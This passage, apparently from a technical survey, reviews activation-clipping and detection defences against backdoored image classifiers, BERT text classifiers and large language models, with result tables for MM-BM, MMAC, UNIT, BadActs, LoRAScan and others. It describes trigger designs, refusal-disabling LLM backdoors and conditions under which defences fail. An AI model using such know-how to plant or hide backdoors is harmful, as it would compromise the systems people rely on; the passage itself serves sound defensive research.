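A tighter bound of 2.5 could still stop this trigger, because the ten channels could then add at most 4 and the source class would win by 2. But some clean images produce activations between 2.5 and 3, and the tighter bound would distort them. The backdoor's failure would also no longer show that the trigger had produced abnormal values. The main clipping methods tighten the bounds as far as clean accuracy allows, so a low attack success rate supports the outlier hypothesis only if clean accuracy has barely changed.

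### One bound per channel

Wang and colleagues introduced a clipping method, MM-BM, alongside their maximum-margin detector. It learns the bounds from a few clean images and leaves the network's weights alone. All positions in a channel's map share one bound, because the same filter produces them. The method minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,C}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|z_l\|_2,$$

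where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of clean images, $C$ is the number of classes, $g_c$ is the original logit of class $c$, $\bar g_c$ is the logit after clipping, and $z_l$ lists the bounds in layer $l$. The first term penalises changes to the clean logits, and the second penalises large bounds.

The bounds start so high that they clip nothing. The method then increases $\lambda$ while the clipped network classifies at least 95% of the clean images correctly, and reduces it otherwise. Wang and colleagues compare logits instead of training on the labels because training on the labels would push the correct logit even higher, which could overfit a small set of images.

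While a bound is above every clean activation, lowering it doesn't change the clean logits, so the penalty keeps pushing it down. The bound settles roughly where lowering it further would change the clean logits too much. If clean images never activate a channel, its bound can fall towards zero. Clipping then has the same effect as pruning a dormant channel, even if the trigger only raised that channel to a value ordinary for its layer.

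In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues clipped only the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers, using 20 clean images per class. They tested a BadNets patch, a blended patch, a single-colour square and a single brightened pixel, each with one source class and with nine. Clipping reduced the attack success rates from 91–100% to 2–12% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 points. Fine-pruning the clipped networks with 500 clean images per class brought all eight attack success rates below 3%. These results did not extend to the chessboard pattern, as expected from its modest activations.

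MM-BM also worked on ten networks in which every class was a target with its own patch. The average attack success rate after clipping was 1.7%, and clean accuracy was 89.3%. Results varied more on other datasets. On German traffic signs, clipping cut the blended patch's success rate from 100% to 1.5%, but the single-pixel trigger still worked 27% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same optimisation on triggered images labelled with the target class, which gives the smallest bounds that still let the backdoor work. In the first convolutional layer of a BadNets network, some channels needed clearly higher bounds for triggered images than for clean ones. This is stronger evidence than a plot of activations that the backdoor needs large values, because the optimisation removes any excess the backdoor doesn't need. The result covers only one layer of one network.

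### Limiting the largest margin

The size of a bound is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose two channels both have a bound of 5, but one has an outgoing weight ten times as large. Tightening that channel's bound limits the trigger ten times as much as tightening the other's by the same amount, yet MM-BM penalizes both bounds equally. The penalty also depends on each channel's arbitrary scale.

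Wang and colleagues address this with MMAC, which keeps the first term of the objective but replaces the penalty on the bounds with a penalty on the largest margin that any input can produce. This matches the $2\tau$ argument, which concerns the trigger's total contribution. The new penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\bar g_c(x_{jc};Z) - \max_{k \ne c}\bar g_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big],$$

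where $x_{1c}, \dots, x_{Jc}$ are inputs that give class $c$ the highest margins a search can find. The best inputs depend on the bounds, and the best bounds depend on the inputs, so the method alternates between them.

1. It holds the bounds fixed, starts from random images and adjusts their pixels until the margin of class $c$ stops rising. It does this from several starting points (50 per class on CIFAR-10) because a search can get stuck at a local peak, and it covers every class because the defender doesn't know the target.
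2. It holds those images fixed and adjusts the bounds to reduce the objective.
3. After several adjustments, the old images may no longer have the highest margins, so it searches again.

The repeated searches make MMAC slow. It took about 274 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 25 seconds for MM-BM. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* reports 261 seconds on a ResNet-32, about a sixth of the time needed to train that network from scratch.

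The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class, or about 500 in all. The last two columns give accuracy on triggered inputs.

| Attack | Attack success, before | MM-BM | MMAC | Clean accuracy, before | MM-BM | MMAC | Triggered inputs, MM-BM | MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 83.6% |
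| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 91.6% | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| No attack | – | – | – | 91.4% | 88.7% | 87.5% | – | – |

Both methods also recovered the true class for most triggered images. WaNet was the only one of these attacks for which MMAC reduced the success rate clearly more than MM-BM did. MM-BM's results for WaNet had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a few networks may account for much of the difference.

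The last row matters to a defender who clips every downloaded network without knowing whether it has a backdoor. MMAC raised the error of a clean CIFAR-10 network from 8.6% to 12.5%. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1% on clean traffic-sign networks, but by only half a percentage point on Tiny ImageNet. MMAC was also less effective against a blended patch with a single source class, where the attack still succeeded 16% of the time.

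Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for MMAC. They treat the clipped network as linear around a clean image $x_s$ from the source class, so that a small trigger $v$ gives the target class a lead of roughly

$$\bar g_t(x_s) - \bar g_s(x_s) + v \cdot \big(\nabla \bar g_t(x_s) - \nabla \bar g_s(x_s)\big).$$

They argue that, on such images, clipping hardly changes the source class's logit or its slope but can reduce the target class's logit and slope, perhaps enough to make the total negative.

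The linear argument doesn't cover the most important case, in which all the activations at $x_s$ are below their bounds. The clipped and original networks are then identical around that image, so the linear estimate predicts the same response to the trigger in both. In the opening example, the bound of 3 has no effect until the trigger pushes the channel above it. The experiments therefore support clipping better than the linear argument does.

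### A boundary for every neuron

*UNIT* gives each neuron its own boundary. In a convolutional layer, this can mean a separate value for each position in a channel's map. The method is based on a comparison of clean and triggered activations in the top 1% of neurons in the 12th layer, ranked with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output.

The argument for clipping rather than pruning depends on hybrid neurons, which contribute to both ordinary classification and the backdoor. Pruning either removes such a neuron entirely or leaves it unchanged. If the trigger activates the neuron more strongly than ordinary features do, capping its activation can remove most of its contribution to the backdoor while preserving its contribution to ordinary classification.

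*UNIT* tested a simple approach that sets every boundary at the neuron's mean activation on clean inputs plus a fixed number of standard deviations. The test network had a DFST backdoor, with an original clean accuracy of 92.25% and an attack success rate of 99.77%. At 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was about 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 20% of the time. At 1.5, the attack success rate fell to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Evidently, some neurons needed tighter boundaries than others to block the backdoor without clipping ordinary features.

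*UNIT* therefore adjusts each boundary separately. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(M_\sigma(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\|\sigma\|_1,$$

where $\sigma$ lists the boundaries, $M_\sigma$ is the clipped network and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification error measure, cross-entropy. The boundaries start at four standard deviations above the mean. Four-fifths of the clean images serve to adjust them, and the rest serve to check accuracy. After each step, the method halves $\alpha$ if accuracy has fallen by more than the defender's budget, normally 2 points, and doubles it otherwise. It keeps the tightest boundaries that stayed within the budget. On the DFST network, this gave an attack success rate of 4.0% and a clean accuracy of 91.6%.

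Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, the average attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%, a drop slightly larger than the budget. The attack success rate was below 7% for every attack except Adap-Blend, which still worked 15% of the time. The process took about 20 seconds per network, and clipping made the network about 2.5% slower.

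### How much of the backdoor lies outside the clean range

*UNIT* repeated the defence on the Trojan attack with different accuracy budgets. Changing the budget helps distinguish abnormal activations from ordinary ones, because removing values that clean images never reach should barely reduce accuracy.

| Accuracy budget | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.73% | 100% |
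| 0.01 points | 94.08% | 4.01% |
| 0.1 points | 93.89% | 3.56% |
| 2 points | 92.38% | 2.17% |
| 5 points | 88.36% | 1.40% |
| 10 points | 84.21% | 1.12% |

Under the strictest limit on accuracy loss, clipping removed nearly the whole backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 0.65 points. Allowing clean accuracy to fall ten points further reduced the attack success rate by only three more points. This is among the best evidence for the removal claim, because most of the activation the backdoor relied on contributed almost nothing to classifying clean images. However, the Trojan trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons, so the same test on DFST or Adap-Blend would be better evidence about backdoors in general.

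Another test compared capping each excessive activation with setting it to zero. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 5.6% with capping and 15.2% with zeroing. Clean accuracy was also about 0.8 points higher with capping. Zeroing is like pruning a neuron, but only for inputs that make its output high. It does more harm than capping to an ordinary image that crosses the boundary, so the boundaries must be looser for the same allowed loss of accuracy, and more of the backdoor remains. *UNIT* gives a similar explanation in terms of hybrid neurons.

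Clipping different layers shows where the excess matters. The table gives attack success rates after clipping.

| Attack | First two layers only | Last two layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Trojan | 5.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Reflection | 74.8% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Instagram filter | 78.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| DFST | 76.6% | 34.8% | 4.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 78.7% | 57.8% | 15.0% |

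Early clipping stopped the patch-like triggers because the first layers already respond strongly to them. A reflection or a colour filter consists of ordinary-looking local features, and the network seems to recognise the combination only in later layers. Clipping just two layers did not stop DFST or Adap-Blend, whichever pair was chosen. These backdoors may depend on activations that are moderately too high at several depths, which would explain why clipping everywhere works better than one tight set of bounds. The results also suggest that clipping three layers near the input, as MM-BM does, works better against patches than against image-wide triggers.

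### Less data and other architectures

*UNIT* still reduced the average attack success rate to 8.4% with only 50 clean images, though clean accuracy fell to 87.6%. The usual split leaves ten of these images for checking accuracy. One additional mistake then counts as a ten-point loss, so the method can't measure a loss as small as the 2 points it allows. The lack of data weakened the defense most against Adap-Blend, whose success rate rose from 15% to 59%.

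Rare poisoning was less of a problem for clipping. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the BadNets patch, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time after clipping, compared with 37% after adversarial neuron pruning and 49% after neural attention distillation. Clipping lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points. *UNIT* also tested backdoors that respond to the patch only on images from one chosen class, so the network must combine the patch with ordinary features. Clipping reduced their success rates from about 98% to between 0% and 4.4%.

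Clipping also worked on a ResNet-101, a much deeper network than the ResNet-18. The attack success rate fell below 2%, clean accuracy fell by about three points, and the process took about a minute. *UNIT* also tested clipping on a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, bounding the outputs of each attention layer, where the network combines information from different parts of the image. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.2%, roughly tripling the error on ordinary images. This test shows that clipping can work on a transformer, but one patch attack on one network is little evidence of how common extreme activations are in transformers.

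### Activation functions with different limits

An upper bound suits ReLU because ReLU outputs can't go below zero. LeakyReLU instead multiplies negative values by a small factor, such as 0.1, so its outputs have no lower bound. A trigger can then help the target class by lowering a channel's activation. If the channel's outgoing weight is −2 and the trigger moves its activation from 0 to −3, this adds 6 in the target class's favor, and an upper bound doesn't prevent it. A lower bound of −0.5 would reduce the contribution to 1.

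Wang and colleagues found such extremes in both directions in the first layer of a LeakyReLU network with a BadNets backdoor, so they learned both a lower and an upper limit for each channel. MMAC reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 4.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.2%. Accuracy on triggered inputs reached 75.7%, about eight points lower than in the ReLU experiments.

The lower limits may not have been essential. *UNIT*, which sets only upper limits, cut the success rate of a BadNets backdoor in its own LeakyReLU network from 100% to 1.0%. Both results can be true, because a backdoor may use large negative values and still fail once its large positive values are gone. An attacker who knew that a defender used only upper limits would have more reason to rely on large negative values.

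*UNIT* also tested networks that use sigmoid, which limits every activation to between 0 and 1, and tanh, which limits it to between −1 and 1. Backdoors in these networks worked at least 99.8% of the time, so backdoors don't need the unlimited activations that ReLU permits. An output of 1 can still be unusually high for a neuron that usually outputs 0.1, and clipping reduced the success rates to 5.3% and 6.0%.

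### Learning the bounds from poisoned data

MM-BM, MMAC and *UNIT* all need images the defender knows are clean. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) proposes a method for defenders who have only the poisoned training set. The method runs every training image through the backdoored network and scores how well the prediction matches the label. It keeps the best-matching images from each class, 2,500 in total. It then learns activation bounds from these images with MM-BM's objective and retrains only the final layer.

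The first step seems risky because poisoned images may pass the filter. The backdoor makes the network assign triggered images to the target class with high confidence, so its predictions may match their false labels as well as they match the true labels of genuine images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about half the images labelled as the target class carry the trigger. If many of them passed the filter, the objective would preserve the logits that the defender wants to change.

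The filtered images worked about as well as clean ones. After clipping, the attack success rates with the two kinds of images differed by no more than about one percentage point for BadNets, the blended pattern and WaNet, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The filter must have removed most of the harmful images, or clipping must still work when a few remain. Xu and colleagues found that the final attack success rate rose when they selected too many images, probably because more poisoned ones got in.

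On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, clipping alone left attack success rates between 20% and 29%, and retraining the last layer reduced them to between 6.6% and 8.9%. On CIFAR-100, clipping alone brought every attack success rate below 1%, and retraining mostly did harm. For the blended pattern at 10% poisoning, retraining lowered the attack success rate from 0.44% to 0.29% but also lowered clean accuracy from 62.9% to 50.6%.

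*Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification*, by Xu, Gu and Sakurai, describes a method that takes less computation and uses neither the filter nor the optimisation. It sets each bound to the mean activation on the training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success rates after clipping were 1.1% for BadNets and 9.8% for both the blended pattern and WaNet. Clean accuracy was between 85.9% and 90.9%.

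This rule has the same masking problem as Lipschitz pruning, because the poisoned images raise the bound meant to limit their activations. Suppose a channel outputs 2 on every clean image and 12 on every triggered one. With 1% of the images poisoned, a bound three standard deviations above the mean is about 5.1, which removes most of the trigger's effect. With 10% poisoned, the bound is 12, so clipping changes nothing. Good results at 1% therefore don't show that the rule would work under heavier poisoning.

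Clipping with clean data may also get harder as the poisoning rate rises. The next table gives the attack success rates that Xu and colleagues measured after applying MM-BM's clipping to CIFAR-10 networks. The results at a 1% poisoning rate come from their work on the simpler rule, and the others come from *PAD-FT*.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 11.3% | 28.1% |
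| Blended | 11.7% | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| WaNet | 10.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |

The two sets of experiments used slightly different versions of ResNet-18, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole change. The pattern matches the *BackdoorBench* results for Lipschitz pruning. But *UNIT* reduced the BadNets success rate to about 1% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 50%, so heavy poisoning doesn't always defeat clipping. The choice of bounds may matter more.

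### Overfitting without an attacker

Clipping can also improve networks that have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on unbalanced data, in which the most common class had 10 or 100 times as many images as the rarest. Such networks tend to predict the common classes too often. Wang and colleagues suspected that this bias, like a backdoor, came from overfitting that inflates some of the network's activations.

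MMAC's objective is unsuitable here because it preserves the logits on clean images, and those logits reflect the bias. A variant called MMOM replaces the first term with the cross-entropy error on a small, balanced set of labelled images. It keeps the penalty on large margins and still leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets. In the long-tailed data, class sizes shrink steadily, while in the two-level data, half the classes are common and half are rare.

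| Training data | CIFAR-10, before | After | CIFAR-100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, 100 to 1 | 73.4% | 81.0% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Long-tailed, 10 to 1 | 87.8% | 88.4% | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Two-level, 100 to 1 | 67.9% | 77.4% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Two-level, 10 to 1 | 86.1% | 88.2% | 53.1% | 54.5% |

The largest gains came on CIFAR-10 with severe imbalance, where accuracy rose a lot on rare classes and fell slightly on common ones. The one overall loss came on a version of CIFAR-100 with only five training images per rare class. The network had barely learned to recognise those classes from so few images, and clipping can't add features the network never learned. On networks trained with balanced data, MMOM changed accuracy by about 0.2 points or less.

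These results suggest that an ordinary imbalance in the data can inflate activations in some channels, as a backdoor does. Capping those activations lets weaker evidence for rare classes affect the prediction. A defender therefore can't treat large activations, or an improvement after clipping, as proof of an attack.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. In a separate comparison of settings on long-tailed CIFAR-10, MMOM reached 80.1% accuracy without the margin penalty and at most 80.8% with it. Most of the gain must therefore have come from fitting the bounds to balanced, labelled images. This is a form of fine-tuning and could correct the bias even if no activation were abnormally large. MMAC's original objective, which limits margins but preserves clean logits, lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%.

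The maximum-margin detector provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more images of trucks. The detector handled moderate imbalance correctly, but under severe imbalance it wrongly flagged the networks as backdoored because the truck class had an abnormally large margin. They also trained a network on a poisoned dataset with exactly 4,000 images per class. The detector flagged it with near certainty, so the backdoor had inflated the target class's margin even without class imbalance.

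## Comparing normal and bounded responses to flag single inputs

Permanently clipping a network's activations can stop the few inputs that carry a trigger, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. A defender can avoid part of that loss by keeping both the original and clipped networks and comparing their outputs. Clipping should barely change the output for a clean image and change it a lot for a triggered one, so a large change suggests that the input carries a trigger.

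### The margin that clipping removes

Wang and colleagues added such a test to MMAC, their clipping method that limits a network's largest margins, and named the combination MMDF. Let $c^*$ be the class that the original network predicts for an image $x$. The test statistic is

$$S(x) = \Big[g_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k \ne c^*} g_k(x)\Big] - \Big[\bar g_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k \ne c^*} \bar g_k(x)\Big],$$

where $g$ and $\bar g$ are the logits before and after clipping. The first bracket is the margin of $c^*$ in the original network. The second is the margin of the same class in the clipped network, which is negative if clipping has changed the prediction.

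The defender computes $S$ for the clean images and fits a Gaussian to the results. This null distribution describes how $S$ varies when there is no trigger. MMDF flags an input if a clean image would have a score at least that high with a probability below 0.005, which puts the threshold about 2.58 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is about 1.5. For an ordinary stop sign, "stop" leads by a margin of 8 in the original network and 7.6 in the clipped one, so the score is 0.4 and the image passes. With the sticker on the sign, "speed limit" leads by 4 in the original network and 1 in the clipped one, so the score is 3 and MMDF flags the image.

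Clipping alone would have failed on this image, because the model still predicts "speed limit" afterward. A fixed limit on the margin would also have failed, since the clean image's margin is twice the triggered one's. The comparison works because each image's score depends on how much of its own margin remains after clipping.

If an image passes, the defender keeps the original network's answer. If it is flagged, the defender can either refuse to classify it or use the clipped network's highest-scoring class other than $c^*$. In the example, that class is "stop". The table compares the second option with clipping alone on CIFAR-10.

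| Attack | Attack success, MMAC | MMDF | Clean accuracy, MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.2% | 0.1% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Blended patch | 4.0% | 1.2% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| WaNet | 4.2% | 2.7% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Input-aware | 1.7% | 3.4% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Clean-label | 1.7% | 0.01% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| No attack | – | – | 87.5% | 89.0% |

MMDF did better than clipping alone on most attacks, with the exception of the input-aware attack. It also detected most chessboard images, which clipping alone often misses. When a triggered image passes the test, MMDF returns the original network's answer, even if the clipped network would have classified the image correctly. For example, if the target class leads by 1 before clipping and trails by 0.2 afterward, the score is only 1.2, so the image passes and the attack succeeds.

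The false alarm rate was well above the nominal 0.5%. Only flagged images can lower clean accuracy, which fell from 91.4% to 89.0% on networks without a backdoor, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of ordinary images. On traffic signs, with only five clean images per class, it flagged at least 4.5%. Wang and colleagues note that a small clean set gives an inaccurate null distribution. Another likely cause is that MMDF learns the bounds from the same clean images, which keeps their scores lower than those of new images. Because the rule excludes the network's original answer for any flagged image, a false alarm on a correctly classified image always produces an error.

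Subtle triggers are harder to separate from clean images. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each attack. The scores were clearly separated for the two attacks that use a visible patch, BadNets and clean-label, but overlapped for the others. When scores overlap, a defender has to accept more missed triggers or more false alarms. In the WaNet networks, MMDF missed few triggers, but clean accuracy was almost four points lower than with no defence.

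### Intervals for text classifiers

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined a test and a repair for text classifiers. The paper used BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers that successive blocks update. These numbers can be negative, so each neuron needs a lower bound as well as an upper one.

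The test starts from each neuron's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on clean text. An input's score is the share of its $N$ activations $r_i$ that fall within three standard deviations of the mean:

$$\mathrm{NAS}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - \mu_i| \le 3\sigma_i\,\big].$$

A low score is suspicious. The version of BERT they used has 9,216 neurons, 768 in each of 12 blocks. If every neuron's output followed a Gaussian distribution, about 25 would be out of range on an ordinary text. A trigger that pushed 200 more out of range would lower the score from 0.997 to 0.976. As with Vyas and colleagues' detector, the score depends only on how many neurons are out of range, so a trigger that moved a single neuron by 50 standard deviations would hardly change it.

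To repair the network, the defender learns an interval for each neuron. The training objective is the same as MM-BM's, except that it penalises the width of the interval instead of the height of the bound. This gives the narrowest intervals that keep accuracy on clean text above a chosen level. When the test flags an input, the network clips any activation that falls outside its interval to the nearest end. With an interval from −1 to 2, for example, a value of −4 becomes −1.

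Yi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger, with 20% of the training data poisoned. One inserts a rare string such as "cf", and another inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The other two rewrite the text, one in the style of the Bible and the other with a fixed sentence structure that puts a subordinate clause first. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. The table gives the success rates with *BadActs*.

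| Dataset | Rare words | Added sentence | Biblical style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 18.9% | 31.3% | 57.7% | 48.8% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 6.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| HSOL (offensive language) | 6.2% | 10.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 7.9% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 11.8% |

The paper gives 51.2% for syntax on SST-2, which looks like a misprint for 48.8%. With two classes, the success rate and the accuracy on triggered texts must add up to 100%, and the paper's overall average fits 48.8%.

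Style and syntax attacks still worked at least 87% of the time against two earlier defences, which delete suspicious words. When the trigger is the style of the whole text, there is no single word to delete. *BadActs* did much better, though style and syntax triggers still often worked against it on the first three datasets.

The backdoor did not cause all of those remaining successes. A BERT classifier without a backdoor misread 34% of the offensive HSOL texts in biblical style as harmless and 40% of those with the altered syntax, presumably because the rewriting had removed some of the offence. *BadActs* therefore came within 14 points of the best result a defender could expect on HSOL for style and within 7 points for syntax. On SST-2, the clean classifier misread fewer than 20% of the rewritten reviews, which means much of the backdoor's effect survived there.

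The test's average AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best earlier detector. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. However, a modern film review in biblical prose might produce unusual activations in any network, and Yi and colleagues did not report the same test on a network without a backdoor. The result therefore shows that the test can detect these texts, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor causes the unusual activations.

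*BadActs* sets its threshold so that the test flags 20% of clean texts. These texts then go through the bounded network, which usually classifies them correctly. If the defender rejected them instead, 20% would be far too many. Average clean accuracy was 93.1% with the test and 90.7% when every text went through the bounded network. The average attack success rate was 23.9% with the test and 22.3% without it. The test therefore mainly protects clean accuracy. In MMDF, the test also helps stop the attack, because it excludes the class that the original network chose.

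Yi and colleagues also trained backdoors on SST-2 with a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean activations. The penalty lowered accuracy on triggered texts after the repair from 81% to 75% for rare-word triggers and from 57% to 44% for syntactic triggers. It substantially reduced the overall distance, but some neurons remained far from their clean values.

### Very large activations in ordinary language models

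Rules based on activation size are harder to apply to large language models, because some of their activations are enormous in normal use. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values are up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur in two fixed dimensions of the hidden state, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly constant regardless of the input and act as bias terms.

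Removing massive activations can ruin a model's predictions. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Setting the massive activations to zero raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, but Falcon-2-11B's only from 4.91 to 5.28. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be badly affected. Replacing the activations with their averages left perplexity almost unchanged in nearly every test.

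A single cap for a whole layer could therefore ruin a language model while missing a trigger whose values are much smaller. A separate range for each neuron is safer, but it can also fail if the defender calculates it from all tokens together. Suppose a neuron outputs 2,000 at the first token of a 100-token text and stays near zero at the others. Its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is about 199, so a bound three standard deviations above the mean is about 617. That bound would cut the normal value of 2,000 by more than two-thirds, yet it would let a trigger raise the neuron to 500 at a later token. The defender would need separate ranges for the first token and the rest.

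### Evidence from backdoored language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of capping individual neurons against a backdoor in a large generative language model. The closest experiment is in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The table gives the average values of three features in a backdoored Gemma-2-9B model that sorts news by topic.

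| Feature | Clean text | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 70759 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| 22694 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

A shared cap of 20 would not change the first feature, even though the trigger makes it 35 times larger. It would distort the second on clean text, and it would not change the third, which the trigger switches off. Separate ranges, each with an upper and a lower limit, could catch the trigger's effect on all three if individual values stay close to these averages.

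Zeng and colleagues took the features that had shifted most, relative to their usual variation, and replaced their values with those from a reference model. They tested this on three models, three datasets and six attacks. The highest attack success rate was 15.4% with a clean fine-tuned model as the reference and 28.2% with the public base model. This is good evidence that the shifted features matter to the backdoor, but resetting is more powerful than capping because it brings in another model's response to the same text. The reported figures also come from the settings that worked best for each method with little loss of clean accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not have chosen those settings by measuring attack success.

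*LoRAScan* (Obidov et al., 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a relative measure. It screens prompts for models with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. At each site where the adapter attaches, it compresses the layer's input to a short list of numbers and then expands it again. *LoRAScan* computes a spike score from how large the compressed values are and how concentrated they are in a few tokens. Using 40 clean prompts, it selects the 5% of sites where this score varies least. It then averages how many standard deviations a new prompt's scores are above normal at those sites.

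Across 75 backdoored adapters, the median spike score for triggered prompts was 1.78 times that for clean ones, yet *LoRAScan* rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts. An increase of this size is easy to detect at a site where clean scores vary little. If clean scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 17.8 is almost 16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be less than two. Monitoring all the sites caught 81% of triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%. *LoRAScan* also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, although its threshold would reject about 0.1% if the scores followed a Gaussian distribution. It rejects prompts without changing any activations, so its results can't show whether the spikes cause the attacker's output.

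Other backdoors may be harder for such a test to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. It ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their role in processing the trigger and, separately, in encoding the output language. The top ten heads in each ranking had three to six in common, depending on the model. If a trigger mostly activates the same components as ordinary French text, its activations may be within the normal range. However, the trigger's signal isn't necessarily identical to that of ordinary text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in the same family of models, the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language detectors miss.

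Backdoors that disable a model's refusals raise a similar problem. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts with a trigger came to resemble harmless prompts, so overall distance from harmless text is a poor way to detect them. The backdoor was still detectable in individual neurons, and the researchers weakened those whose average activation rose by a large proportion or changed sign. Changing 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95%.

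A backdoor can also be obvious in a combination of neurons but not in any single one. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, estimated one direction per layer from the average difference between triggered and ordinary responses, then edited the weights so that each of those layers could no longer write along its direction. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. The method requires the defender to know the trigger, but it doesn't require any neuron to have an extreme value. In a layer with 2,500 neurons, a shift of length 10 along such a direction could move each neuron by only 0.2, and caps on individual neurons might then remove almost none of the shift.

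## Tests against attacks with weak or absent outliers

Image classifiers can also have backdoors that work without pushing any channel far outside its usual range. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the faint chessboard pattern barely raises the channels' largest activations, while a BadNets patch raises some of them a lot. The pattern is older than the clipping methods, so its designers were not trying to evade them.

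### The chessboard pattern

The table gives results for the chessboard pattern on CIFAR-10, where every class except the target is a source class. The I-BAU defence learns a separate disturbance for each clean image, then fine-tunes the network to ignore such disturbances.

| Defence | Clean images per class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
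| None | – | 99.26% | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| MM-BM | 50 | 81.77% | 88.5% | 14.2% |
| MMAC | 50 | 26.19% | 87.9% | 52.1% |
| MMDF | 50 | 0.45% | 89.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 55.53% | 90.7% | 19.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 500 | 63.72% | 88.5% | 32.0% |
| Neural attention distillation | 200 | 2.92% | 81.3% | 79.9% |
| I-BAU | 100 | 3.16% | 89.6% | 84.6% |

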